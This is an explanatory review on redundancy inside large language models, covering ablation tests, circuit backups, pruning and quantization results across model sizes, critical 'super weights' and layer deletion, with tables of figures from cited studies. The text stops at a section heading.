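# Redundancy and complexity inside larger language models

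## What redundancy and complexity mean in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its parameters are the numerical weights that training adjusts, and developers have built models with anywhere from a few million to more than a trillion of them. Adding parameters improves the predictions, but the gains shrink in a fairly regular way as the model grows. Researchers are less sure what the added parameters do inside the model.

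A larger model might represent more distinct properties of text than a smaller one and run more distinct procedures on them. Or it might have much the same properties and procedures, with more copies of each and finer precision. It might also do some of both, and the mixture may differ from one part of the model to another.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) gave models of different sizes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and traced how each model arrived at "Mary". The method was nearly the same in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Some parts detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The larger models tended to use more parts. The extra parts could be spares, or each could add a small refinement,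 and counting them doesn't show which.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so the vector is always the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as the channel through which layers communicate. A model's width is the length of the vector, and its depth is the number of layers. Together they determine most of the parameter count.

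Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. In the sentence about the store, a head at the last position can fetch "Mary" from near the start. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs independently, each within a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands. Each layer also has a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the strength of the response. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

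After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss, which training drives down, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Because every part adds to the same stream, each one makes its own direct contribution to the logits, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out:

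logits = (token's original vector + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs) × output matrix

That is only the direct contribution. Removing a head in an early layer also changes the input to every later part of the model, which changes those parts' terms in the sum.

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a trained model to see what changes. Researchers either set the part's output to zero or replace it with its average over many texts. Zeroing can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, in which case some of the damage comes from the intervention itself. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that using averages reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

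A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as the text being in French, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the numbers it computes while running). The further a vector points along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. A circuit is a small subset of a model's parts that is enough to reproduce one behaviour. Tigges and colleagues test a candidate circuit by replacing the activations outside it with those from a misleading sentence, then checking that the model still gives the right answer.

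### Three senses of "redundant"

Researchers call a part of a model redundant on different grounds, and the grounds can come apart.

A part is removable if the model performs almost as well without it. This is the sense of redundancy that matters to anyone who wants a smaller or faster model. Whether a part qualifies depends on the texts used for testing, the measure of performance and how much loss counts as little. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that in Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, the parts that looked redundant could change substantially with the objective that guided the search for them. This kind of redundancy is therefore hard to treat as a fixed property of a network.

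A part is duplicated if its weights or activations closely resemble another part's. Checking this only requires comparing numbers, not intervening on the model. The comparison is easy because it leaves out everything that happens downstream of the two parts, but this also makes it weak.

A part is substitutable if another part can produce the same effect on the output. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, argue that redundancy should mean substitutability. In an image transformer, they found that the similarity between two heads barely predicted whether one could replace the other.

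"Complexity" also needs to be split into two concepts, capacity and structural complexity. Capacity is how much a model could store or compute, regardless of what it has learned. Structural complexity is how many distinct features, components or computing steps the trained model uses. A 12-billion-parameter network has the same capacity before and after training, but before training its weights are random and it has no learned structure.

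Even among trained models, parameter count only loosely determines internal structure. Chen, Li and colleagues trained three models with 124 million parameters each and the same depth and width, changing only whether each layer's attention was divided into 6 large heads, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. The losses were nearly identical, at 3.571, 3.575 and 3.578 respectively, but the heads in the 24-head model were noticeably better at replacing one another. Because head size also changes what a single head can do, the experiment cannot show that less overlap between heads caused the lower loss.

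When a developer adds capacity, some of it may go into new features and circuits, which raises structural complexity. Some may go into copies of existing ones, and some may improve precision, for example by giving the same features more dimensions so that they interfere less. Some may have little effect. All of these except the last could lower the loss, so we can't tell them apart from the loss alone.

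### Two identical heads

A toy case shows how the tests differ. Suppose two attention heads, A and B, do the same thing. Each adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a score of 1 is enough for the model to give that answer. The intact model has a score of 2.

| Test | Result | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Score falls to 1, answer still right | A is removable |
| Remove B | Score falls to 1, answer still right | B is removable |
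| Compare A with B | Outputs identical | A and B are duplicates |
| Remove both | Score falls to 0, answer wrong | The pair is necessary |
| Switch both off, then restore A | Score rises from 0 to 1, answer right again | A is sufficient by itself |

Every row is correct, but a researcher who ran only one of the tests could still make a serious mistake. Someone who ablated heads one at a time would find that each of the two heads is dispensable, and might delete both. Adding up the parts that can be removed individually overstates how much of a model can be removed at once.

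The same weakness affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Suppose a small model has two such heads and a larger one has twenty. Single ablation makes every head appear unimportant in both models, so it cannot detect the tenfold increase in copies. Cumulative ablation can detect it, because the small model fails at the second removal and the large one at the twentieth.

Small changes to the example show that the three senses differ. If the answer needs a score of 2, A and B are still perfect duplicates, but neither can be removed. B could replace A only if its output were doubled, which tests of replacement may allow. If A instead finds the answer from word order and B from grammar, their internal workings need not look alike, yet each can compensate if the other is removed.

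The effect of removing A also depends on what is measured. The answer stays the same, but the total score halves. Mueller (2024) raises this as a caveat to his own argument in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. He notes that several causes of one effect in a neural network will often add up, in which case single ablation can find each of them. Single ablation can miss causes when the effect levels off, because a second contribution on top of the first then changes little.

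Philosophers call the levelled-off case overdetermination. Mueller uses their standard example, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if either of them had not thrown, so by a simple counterfactual test neither throw caused it to break. In a variant, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Removing one throw at a time again shows no effect from either, although only Suzy's rock broke the bottle. In neural networks, the first component may also actively suppress the second, so that ablating the first releases the second. When Mueller wrote, researchers had documented backups of this kind in language models, but nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one.

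In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort the connections in a circuit by the same logic. At an AND gate, the receiving part needs all of its inputs. At an OR gate any one input is enough, and at an ADDER gate each input contributes its own amount. The two heads above form an OR gate if the outcome being measured is the answer, and an ADDER gate if it is the score. The researchers tested GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. Removing one connection from an OR gate changed the output very little. The connections into an OR gate also came almost exclusively from parts with the same function, which fits the idea that these parts are interchangeable backups.

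Their analysis also explains why common search methods miss such backups. Methods that start from the intact model and remove parts one by one typically keep one branch of an OR gate and discard the rest. Methods that estimate importance from gradients, meaning the effect of a very small change, find no branch, because near a score of 2 a small change in A makes no difference to the answer. Starting from a disrupted run and restoring parts, as in the last row of the table, recovers OR gates but loses pieces of AND gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues propose running both the removal and restoration searches and combining them.

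*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a measured case of redundancy, also in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help to write the correct name to the output. With them intact, the correct name leads the competing one by 2.57 logits, and ablating all three changes that lead by only 0.28, about a ninth. Eight other heads, nearly inactive until then, take over much of their function. This is called self-repair, in which the remaining parts of a model compensate for an ablated part without retraining. When the researchers removed the three heads and the eight backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. So the three heads are close to removable in the intact model and the eight look irrelevant, but the eleven together matter a great deal.

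### Why model sizes are hard to compare

Each of these tests can give a number for a small model and a number for a large one. Reading the difference as an effect of size is another matter, because models of different sizes differ in much else. The most useful public material for such comparisons is Pythia, a family of eight sizes that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built for research on training and scale. All eight saw about 300 billion tokens of the same English-language text, in the same order and in batches of the same size. That takes out the differences in data that spoil most comparisons between models from different developers. The rest of the design still varies:

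| Model | Layers | Width | Heads per layer | Head size | Heads in total | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 64 | 48 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 64 | 144 | 1,900 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | 384 | 730 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 256 | 128 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 128 | 384 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 80 | 1,024 | 110 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 43 |
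| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 128 | 1,440 | 25 |

Depth grows sixfold from top to bottom, width tenfold and the total number of heads thirtyfold, while head size goes up and down. The 1B model has a third as many heads as the 410M model, and each is four times as large. Ablating one head removes an eighth of a layer's attention in the 1B model and a sixteenth in the 410M model, so the effect of ablating one head is hardly the same quantity in the two. For this reason, Chen, Li and colleagues dropped the smallest Qwen2.5 model, whose heads are half as large as those of the larger Qwen2.5 models, from their size comparison.

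Parameter counts are misleading for small models. Nearly three quarters of the 70M model's parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back, so Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding those tables when measuring size.

Any search within a larger model also has more candidates. Suppose that any two heads in a layer have a 5 per cent chance of closely resembling each other by accident. With 7 other heads in the layer, as in the 70M model, a given head has about a 30 per cent chance of closely resembling at least one of them. With 39 others, as in the 12B model, the chance is about 86 per cent, even though the heads are no more alike. One safeguard is to compare each head with the same number of candidates at every model size. Whether that is the right correction depends on the question being asked. Chen, Li and colleagues report results with and without it, because they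 consider extra candidates a real part of how a larger model works.

Pythia's design confounds model size with the amount of training per parameter. Because every model was trained on the same number of tokens, the 410M model had about 730 tokens per parameter and the 12B model about 25. If the 12B model still performs well after heavy pruning, that may be because large models are redundant, or because 300 billion tokens were too few for it to learn to use all its weights. The 154 saved checkpoints for each model help a little. A researcher could compare the finished 12B model with the 410M checkpoint from about step 5,000, when the smaller model had trained on roughly 10 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter. But the two would still differ in more than size, because the 410M checkpoint has been trained on a thirtieth of the text and is near the beginning of its training schedule.

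The choice of tasks and units can also distort comparisons between model sizes. The behaviours that researchers can trace in small models are the easy ones, and Tigges and colleagues found that all but the weakest Pythia models ended up performing about equally well on their tasks. Such tasks cannot reveal structure that only the larger models have. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that, in twelve models from several developers, the number of components behind a prediction grows far more slowly than the model. The count therefore rises while the share falls, and the two measures can suggest opposite conclusions about redundancy.

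A clean comparison would train the models from scratch on the same text, with the same tokenizer and optimisation settings, and vary only width or only depth. It would keep head size constant, use the same number of candidates in every search, and apply the same test and threshold for acceptable loss. Ideally, it would train several copies of each size so that differences between runs are not mistaken for differences between sizes. Chen, Li and colleagues come close to this with a set of small GPT-2-style models of up to 250 million parameters.

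Even this design can't hold everything else constant as width changes. Width in these models equals the number of heads times head size, so widening a layer with heads of a fixed size means adding heads. The token budget was also fixed, so the widest model trained on less than a third as many tokens per parameter as the narrowest. An experimenter can hold either total tokens or tokens per parameter constant, but not both, when the parameter count changes.

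## How much pruning and quantization models of different sizes survive

Compressing a model is the most direct way to test whether parts of it can be removed. Engineers mostly compress trained models by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, or by quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. Larger models usually lose less performance than smaller ones compressed the same way, though some methods are exceptions. Part of this difference would appear even if large and small models were equally redundant.

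### How the two methods work

Sparsity is the share of weights that a pruning method sets to zero. Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero, regardless of the activations they multiply. But a small weight on a very large activation can matter more than a large weight on one that is nearly always zero.

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, take the activations into account. Their method handles one weight matrix at a time and tries to preserve that matrix's output on a sample of ordinary text. If W is the matrix and X holds its inputs, the method looks for a sparse matrix Ŵ that minimises

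‖WX − ŴX‖²

It chooses which weights to delete, and it also changes the ones that stay. Suppose part of a layer computes 0.3a + 0.5b, and the inputs a and b are nearly always equal. Deleting the first weight leaves 0.5b, which is too small by more than a third. Raising the second weight to 0.8 repairs almost all of the damage. In general, if the method removes a weight w and adjusts the others in the same row as well as possible, the remaining error is

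error = w² / [H⁻¹]

where H = XXᵀ records how the inputs vary together, and [H⁻¹] is the entry on the diagonal of its inverse that belongs to w. This equals w² times the part of w's input that the other inputs cannot predict. So a weight is cheap to remove if it is small or if its input carries little that is new. Computing this exactly for every weight would take far too long in a large model. SparseGPT approximates it, and can prune a model of 175 billion parameters in about four hours on one graphics processor, with no retraining.

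In the example, the deleted weight contributed to the output, and the other weight could replace that contribution only after it was adjusted. SparseGPT may therefore be able to remove a weight even if the original model was using it.

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight, while 4 bits allow only 16 values. GPTQ, the method behind most of the quantization results below, also adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error so far. Quantization tests how precisely training has to set the weights. It doesn't strictly test whether any part is removable, because it deletes nothing. A model can tolerate one kind of compression much better than the other. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) reports that halving LLaMA-2-7B by pruning reduces its accuracy more than shrinking it to a quarter of its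 size by quantization.

### Pruning across model sizes

Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020) made an early comparison in *Train Large, Then Compress*. They trained versions of RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, with 3 to 24 layers and widths from 256 to 1,536, each for the same time, about twelve days. They then fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and removed the smallest weights 15 per cent at a time, retraining briefly after each cut. The larger models could lose a greater share of their weights before accuracy fell, and they also lost less accuracy when quantized. For almost any amount of memory, the best choice was a large, heavily compressed model.

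Li and colleagues also concluded that deep models withstand pruning better than wide ones. In their example, a model with 24 layers of width 768 beat one with 12 layers of width 1,536 at most of the sizes they were pruned to. The comparison isn't quite even, because the wide model starts with about twice as many weights, roughly 340 million against 170 million, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors. It therefore has to lose a much larger share of its weights to reach the same final size.

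Frantar and Alistarh extended the comparison to much larger models using the OPT family, which ranges from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They removed half the weights in each model and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The last column gives the SparseGPT result as a change in loss.

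| OPT model | Perplexity, intact | Half removed by magnitude | Half removed by SparseGPT | Change in loss with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 | +0.29 |
| 350M | 22.00 | 98 | 31.58 | +0.36 |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17,000 | 17.46 | +0.18 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 | +0.08 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 | +0.06 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 | +0.10 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 168 | 9.79 | +0.02 |
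| 66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 | 0.00 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | −0.02 |

With SparseGPT, the damage shrinks from 0.29 to nothing as models get larger, although the 13B model is damaged more than the 2.7B one. The small improvement at 175B seems to be specific to this test text. With magnitude pruning, every model breaks down, and larger models generally break down further. The exception is the 30B model, which is damaged less than any other model above 350M.

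Frantar and Alistarh also tested a third method, AdaPrune, on the three smallest models. It selects weights to remove by magnitude, then adjusts the remaining ones. The loss rose by 0.75, 0.79 and 0.80, so there was hardly any trend with size. Of the three, the 1.3B model had the least damage from SparseGPT and by far the most from magnitude pruning. Whether larger OPT models seem more redundant therefore depends on the pruning method.

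The best pruning method gives the most relevant figure, because a weight is removable if any good method can remove it. Magnitude pruning can remove about 10 per cent of OPT-175B's weights before the model deteriorates noticeably, while SparseGPT can remove up to 60 per cent. Failure with a crude method therefore mainly reflects the method. All such figures are lower bounds, since a better method might remove more. BLOOM, which is almost the same size, tolerates about 30 per cent with magnitude pruning and 50 per cent with SparseGPT. That is three times as much as OPT-175B with the first method, but slightly less with the second.

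More recent work shows how much the method of choosing which parts to remove still matters. Simoncini, Varghese and colleagues (2026), in *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic*, removed whole neurons and attention heads from 27 image and text models with up to 8 billion parameters, without adjusting the remaining weights to compensate. They used gradient descent to learn an importance score for every neuron and head, based on the model's performance under many levels of pruning at once. With half of its computation removed, one mid-sized image model reached 29.4 per cent accuracy using the initial ranking and 59.7 per cent using the learned ranking.

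Larger image models lost much less accuracy when pruned. At 50 per cent sparsity, the smallest model in the DeiT-III family lost 33.2 points of accuracy and the largest lost 5.3. In the DINOv3 family, the smallest lost 26.1 points and the largest lost 1.8.

The results for text were much weaker. Simoncini and colleagues tested embedders, which turn a passage into a single vector for uses such as search. At 60 per cent sparsity, the smallest model in the BGE family lost 10.0 points and the largest still lost 8.7. The Qwen3 embedders showed no consistent benefit from size, losing 18.0 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 19.5 at 4 billion and 15.7 at 8 billion. They are the closest of the tested models to an ordinary language model because they share its architecture. However, they cover a much narrower range of sizes than OPT, and Simoncini and colleagues did not test models that generate text.

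### Why an equal rise in loss is not equal harm

Reducing the loss by 0.02 takes far more parameters in a large model than in a small one, so a 0.02 rise in loss cancels the benefit of more parameters in the large model. All of these comparisons are nevertheless based on counting a given rise in loss, or a given drop in accuracy, as equal harm in every model.

The effect is easy to calculate from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the best-known one in 2022, and it goes by the name of their model, Chinchilla. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, state it as

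loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues put A at 406.4 and α at 0.34. The middle term, 406.4 / N^0.34, is the part of the loss that comes from the model's limited size. Suppose that pruning raises the loss of a 7B model and a 70B model by 0.02 each:

| | 7B model | 70B model |
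|---|---|---|
| Size term before pruning | 0.183 | 0.083 |
| Size term plus 0.02 | 0.203 | 0.103 |
| Parameter count with that size term | 5.2 billion | 37 billion |
| Equivalent loss of parameters | 26% | 47% |

By this measure the 70B model has lost nearly half of its parameters, and the 7B model only a quarter.

Suppose that models had no redundancy, so that zeroing half of a model's weights left it exactly as good as a model trained at half the size. By the same formula, the loss would rise by 0.049 at 7B and by 0.022 at 70B. The damage would therefore shrink with size, as it does for OPT, even without redundancy in either model.

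The percentages in the table are approximate. Kumar and colleagues note that Besiroglu and colleagues got different constants in 2024 when they tried to replicate Hoffmann's fit. The size term shrinks as N grows for any positive α, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the exact constants.

A better test is to compare a pruned model with an intact one that has about as many weights as the pruned model has left. The OPT table allows three such comparisons. Pruning the 2.7B model raises the loss by 0.08, while switching to the intact 1.3B model would raise it by 0.16. At 13B, pruning raises the loss by 0.10, while switching to the 6.7B model would raise it by only 0.07. At 66B, pruning doesn't raise the loss, while switching to the 30B model would raise it by 0.02. So the 66B model seems to have spare weights, beyond what the shrinking size term explains. But spare weights don't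 increase steadily from 2.7B upwards, and at 13B the intact 6.7B model does better than the pruned one.

Li and colleagues had already compared models in this way, so their result is more informative than a list of accuracy drops. Simoncini and colleagues report a similar case for images. In one family, pruned models of 3 and 7 billion parameters gave a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than intact models of 2 and 5 billion. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports that when models were retrained after the removal of whole layers, their final loss followed the number of remaining parameters more closely than the percentage of layers kept.

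### Quantization and the length of training

Larger models may also look redundant only because they were trained on fewer tokens per parameter, as in Pythia. Researchers have studied this problem most closely for quantization.

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models and quantized them afterwards. The damage grew with the amount of training text and, for the same text, was smaller in larger models. They summarise it as

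damage = C × (D^γ₁ / N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃)

where P is the number of bits per weight and C and the three γs are fitted constants. The exponents on D and N came out similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. If the ratio is high enough, further training makes the quantized model worse even while it improves the original. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so that disturbing them does more harm. On this account, a large model's tolerance is partly a sign that it has not yet used its capacity. The models behind the damage formula had at most 220 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors.

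*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) applies the same idea to Pythia, using more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints of models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The fitted formula is

damage = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

In this formula, the exponent on training text is more than twice the exponent on model size, so whether larger models are easier or harder to quantize depends on how much text they are trained on. If a model becomes ten times larger and trains on the same text, the formula predicts about 40 per cent less damage from quantization. If the training text also grows tenfold, so that tokens per parameter stay the same, the predicted damage doubles.

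*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* also estimates how much training it would take for rounding to 4 bits to raise the loss by 0.2. The estimate is 1.4 trillion tokens for a 1B model, or about 1,440 per parameter, and 17 trillion tokens for a 70B model, or only about 250 per parameter. These are long extrapolations, since the Pythia checkpoints were trained on at most 206 billion tokens. A rise of 0.2 also harms the larger model more, so a threshold based on equal harm would be lower for that model.

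Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, dispute that the amount of text is the main cause. They point to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training. In many experiments, the models trained on more text were also trained for longer at a low learning rate, so the two effects are hard to separate.

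SmolLM3, a 3B model, helps separate the effect of more training text from the effect of lowering the learning rate, because its developers kept the rate constant for roughly 10 trillion tokens before reducing it. The damage from quantization rose early on, stayed nearly level through trillions of tokens, then rose sharply when the learning rate fell. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with a 160M model. They lowered the learning rate at several points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, and the damage afterwards was much the same each time. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' design with its original learning-rate schedule, the damage again grew with the amount of training text. With a schedule that kept the rate constant until near the end, the damage grew more slowly in a 70M model and not at all in a 160M model.

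They attribute the damage to how steeply the loss curves around the trained weights. Quantization moves all the weights a short distance from their trained values, which does little harm if the loss is nearly flat there but a lot if it curves steeply. In their runs, higher learning rates led to much lower curvature and less damage, sometimes with no loss of quality in the original model. Averaging the weights from several checkpoints also reduced the damage.

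This evidence makes quantization a weaker gauge of unused capacity. Two models of the same size, trained on the same text to a similar loss, can differ in how well they withstand rounding because of a setting unrelated to how much they have learned. Larger models trained on the same text still withstand quantization better, as Li and colleagues also found. They quantized checkpoints from different stages of training to check whether this advantage came from the larger models' shorter training. Accuracy at 4 bits fell by about the same amount at each stage, but they tested this only on fine-tuned models and with far less training text than is now usual.

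### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Large models can still work after losing half of their weights, yet depend heavily on a few of the rest. Yu, Wang and colleagues found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that removing a single weight could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and leave a model unable to generate text. These "super weights" are in the matrices that write an MLP's output to the residual stream, where they produce extremely large activations.

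In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test on five models, using the weight positions that Yu and colleagues had identified. Zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000 in OLMo-1B and from 10 to about 42,000 in OLMo-7B. Zeroing six weights ruined Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. Zeroing three ruined Llama-3-8B, and zeroing one ruined Mistral-7B.

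On multiple-choice questions, OLMo-1B's accuracy fell to near chance, while OLMo-7B's fell only from 73 to 61 per cent. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater capacity. But Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are at least as large, fell to chance, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

Subramanian and colleagues found that zeroing two weights had no effect in five other models, and they conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. But they chose the largest weights, whereas Yu and colleagues looked for activation spikes. The null results show that a weight can be very large without being critical, but these five models may still have super weights.

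Another study gives reason to doubt that they do. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for small sets of critical neurons, using "neuron" broadly for individual activations in any component. They added noise to the input, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and switched them off, starting with the most changed, until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Switching off between 3 and 45 neurons was enough in every model. Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the five models in which the largest weights made no difference, broke down after losing 11.

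The number of critical neurons has no clear relation to model size. In the Qwen2.5 family it was 3, 11, 5, 10, 4, 45 and 3 for models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In the Llama 3 models it was 4, 4, 5 and 7 at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. The damage also varied widely. Perplexity rose from 10 to about 22,000 in the 72B Qwen model, and by twenty orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. The counts also depend on how the neurons are ranked, since the search goes down one list and does not try every combination.

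Qin and colleagues tried every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity was 17.9 in the intact model, stayed below 18.5 with any one neuron switched off, and stayed below 25 with any three off. With all four off, it reached 1.6 million. Like the two identical heads, all four neurons would have looked dispensable if removed one at a time. They aren't necessarily duplicates, because neurons with different functions can also keep a model working when some of them are removed.

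Removing neurons at random does much less damage. In three models of about 70 billion parameters, switching off up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports the same contrast in two 7B models that process both images and text, where removing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect. Models therefore tolerate pruning well across most of their weights, provided that the pruning method leaves the critical ones in place.

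## What the extra layers of deeper models do

Researchers delete whole layers to test whether a deep model needs all of them. Pruning scattered weights can't show this because it leaves every layer in place. A transformer still runs with some layers missing because the next layer takes whatever is in the residual stream as its input. Researchers need other experiments to find out what the layers compute, and whether deeper models use their added layers for new steps or spread the same steps over more layers.

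### Deleting a run of layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted runs of consecutive layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. To remove n layers, they looked for the run of n that changes the direction of the residual stream least. They measured the change at the last token of each text as

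distance = (1/π) × arccos(x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖))

where x is the stream entering the run and y is the stream leaving it. The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. When it is small, the first layer after the gap receives nearly the input it would have received anyway. After the deletion, the researchers "healed" the model by briefly training a small set of extra weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

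They then tested the models on MMLU, a set of four-choice questions that mostly need factual knowledge. Accuracy stayed nearly level as they removed more layers, then dropped abruptly to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This drop occurred once they had removed 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in the Llama-2 family, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen family. For Llama-2-70B, the drop came between 40 and 50 per cent, or 32 to 40 of its 80 layers.

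Gromov and colleagues found that larger, deeper models were generally more robust to losing layers. They suggest that the smaller models may have had more training for their size, or that deeper models can lose more layers because they have more. But the differences between model families are at least as large as any effect of size. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have nearly the same number of parameters and 32 layers each, but Llama-2-7B could lose more of them.

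Before healing, the loss jumps at about the point where accuracy falls. But after healing, it rises slowly and steadily from the first deletion, with no jump where question answering collapses. Level MMLU accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the deleted layers did nothing. Accuracy can stay the same while the right option's lead over the others shrinks, as in the toy case of the two identical heads.

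Deleting any layers from Llama-2-70B immediately made it worse at some tasks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. The drop on GSM8K may have come from errors building up over a long written answer. To check this, Gromov and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, and accuracy again stayed level over a wide range of deletion. They conclude that shallow layers probably store most of the knowledge and that deeper ones matter for reasoning. The check isn't very strong, because the intact model scored about 43 per cent in this format, against 69 per cent when it answered directly.

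Deleting the deepest layers, apart from the very last, without measuring any angles gave poor results before healing. After healing, the results were almost as good as when angles were used to choose the layers. So which layers are deleted matters much less if the model gets a little retraining, and a low loss after deletion is partly due to that retraining.

### Attention and MLPs

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed the attention and MLP components of layers separately. They scored each component by how much it changed the direction of the residual stream, then removed those with the lowest scores, without retraining. The table gives the change in average accuracy over eight benchmarks, in percentage points.

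| Removed | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of whole layers | −2.4 | −6.2 |
| 20% of whole layers | −7.5 | −19.5 |
| 10% of MLPs | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| 20% of MLPs | −6.3 | −8.0 |
| 40% of attention components | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% of attention components | −3.3 | −2.4 |

Removing attention components harms the larger model less than the smaller one, but removing whole layers harms it more. The difference for attention is much larger in the Llama-3 family. With half of the attention components removed, the 8B model's score on a set of four benchmarks fell from 67.6 to 55.4 per cent, while the 70B model's fell only from 75.1 to 73.3. However, MLPs hold most of a model's parameters, so half of the attention components make up less than a quarter of the weights.

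The results for whole layers conflict with those of Gromov and colleagues. When He and colleagues removed 20 per cent of the layers in Llama-2-70B, its MMLU accuracy dropped from 68.5 to 29.3 per cent, close to guessing. In Gromov and colleagues' experiment, the same model lost about twice as many layers before it collapsed. Healing explains only part of the gap, since Gromov and colleagues found that it moved the point of collapse only slightly. The choice of layers is the more likely cause. Gromov and colleagues looked for a run of consecutive layers whose output resembled its input, while He and colleagues ranked layers one at a time, and layers that each change the stream a little can change it a lot together. As with individual weights, the measured share of removable layers is only a lower bound.

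He and colleagues also looked at whether spare layers result from too little training. They scored the components of MAP-Neo-7B, a model with public checkpoints, every 500 billion tokens of training. The scores of the MLPs and whole layers gradually rose, while those of the attention components stayed low and changed much more slowly. Longer training may therefore put more of the MLPs to use, but it doesn't seem to do the same for attention.

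### Disagreement over which layers are spare

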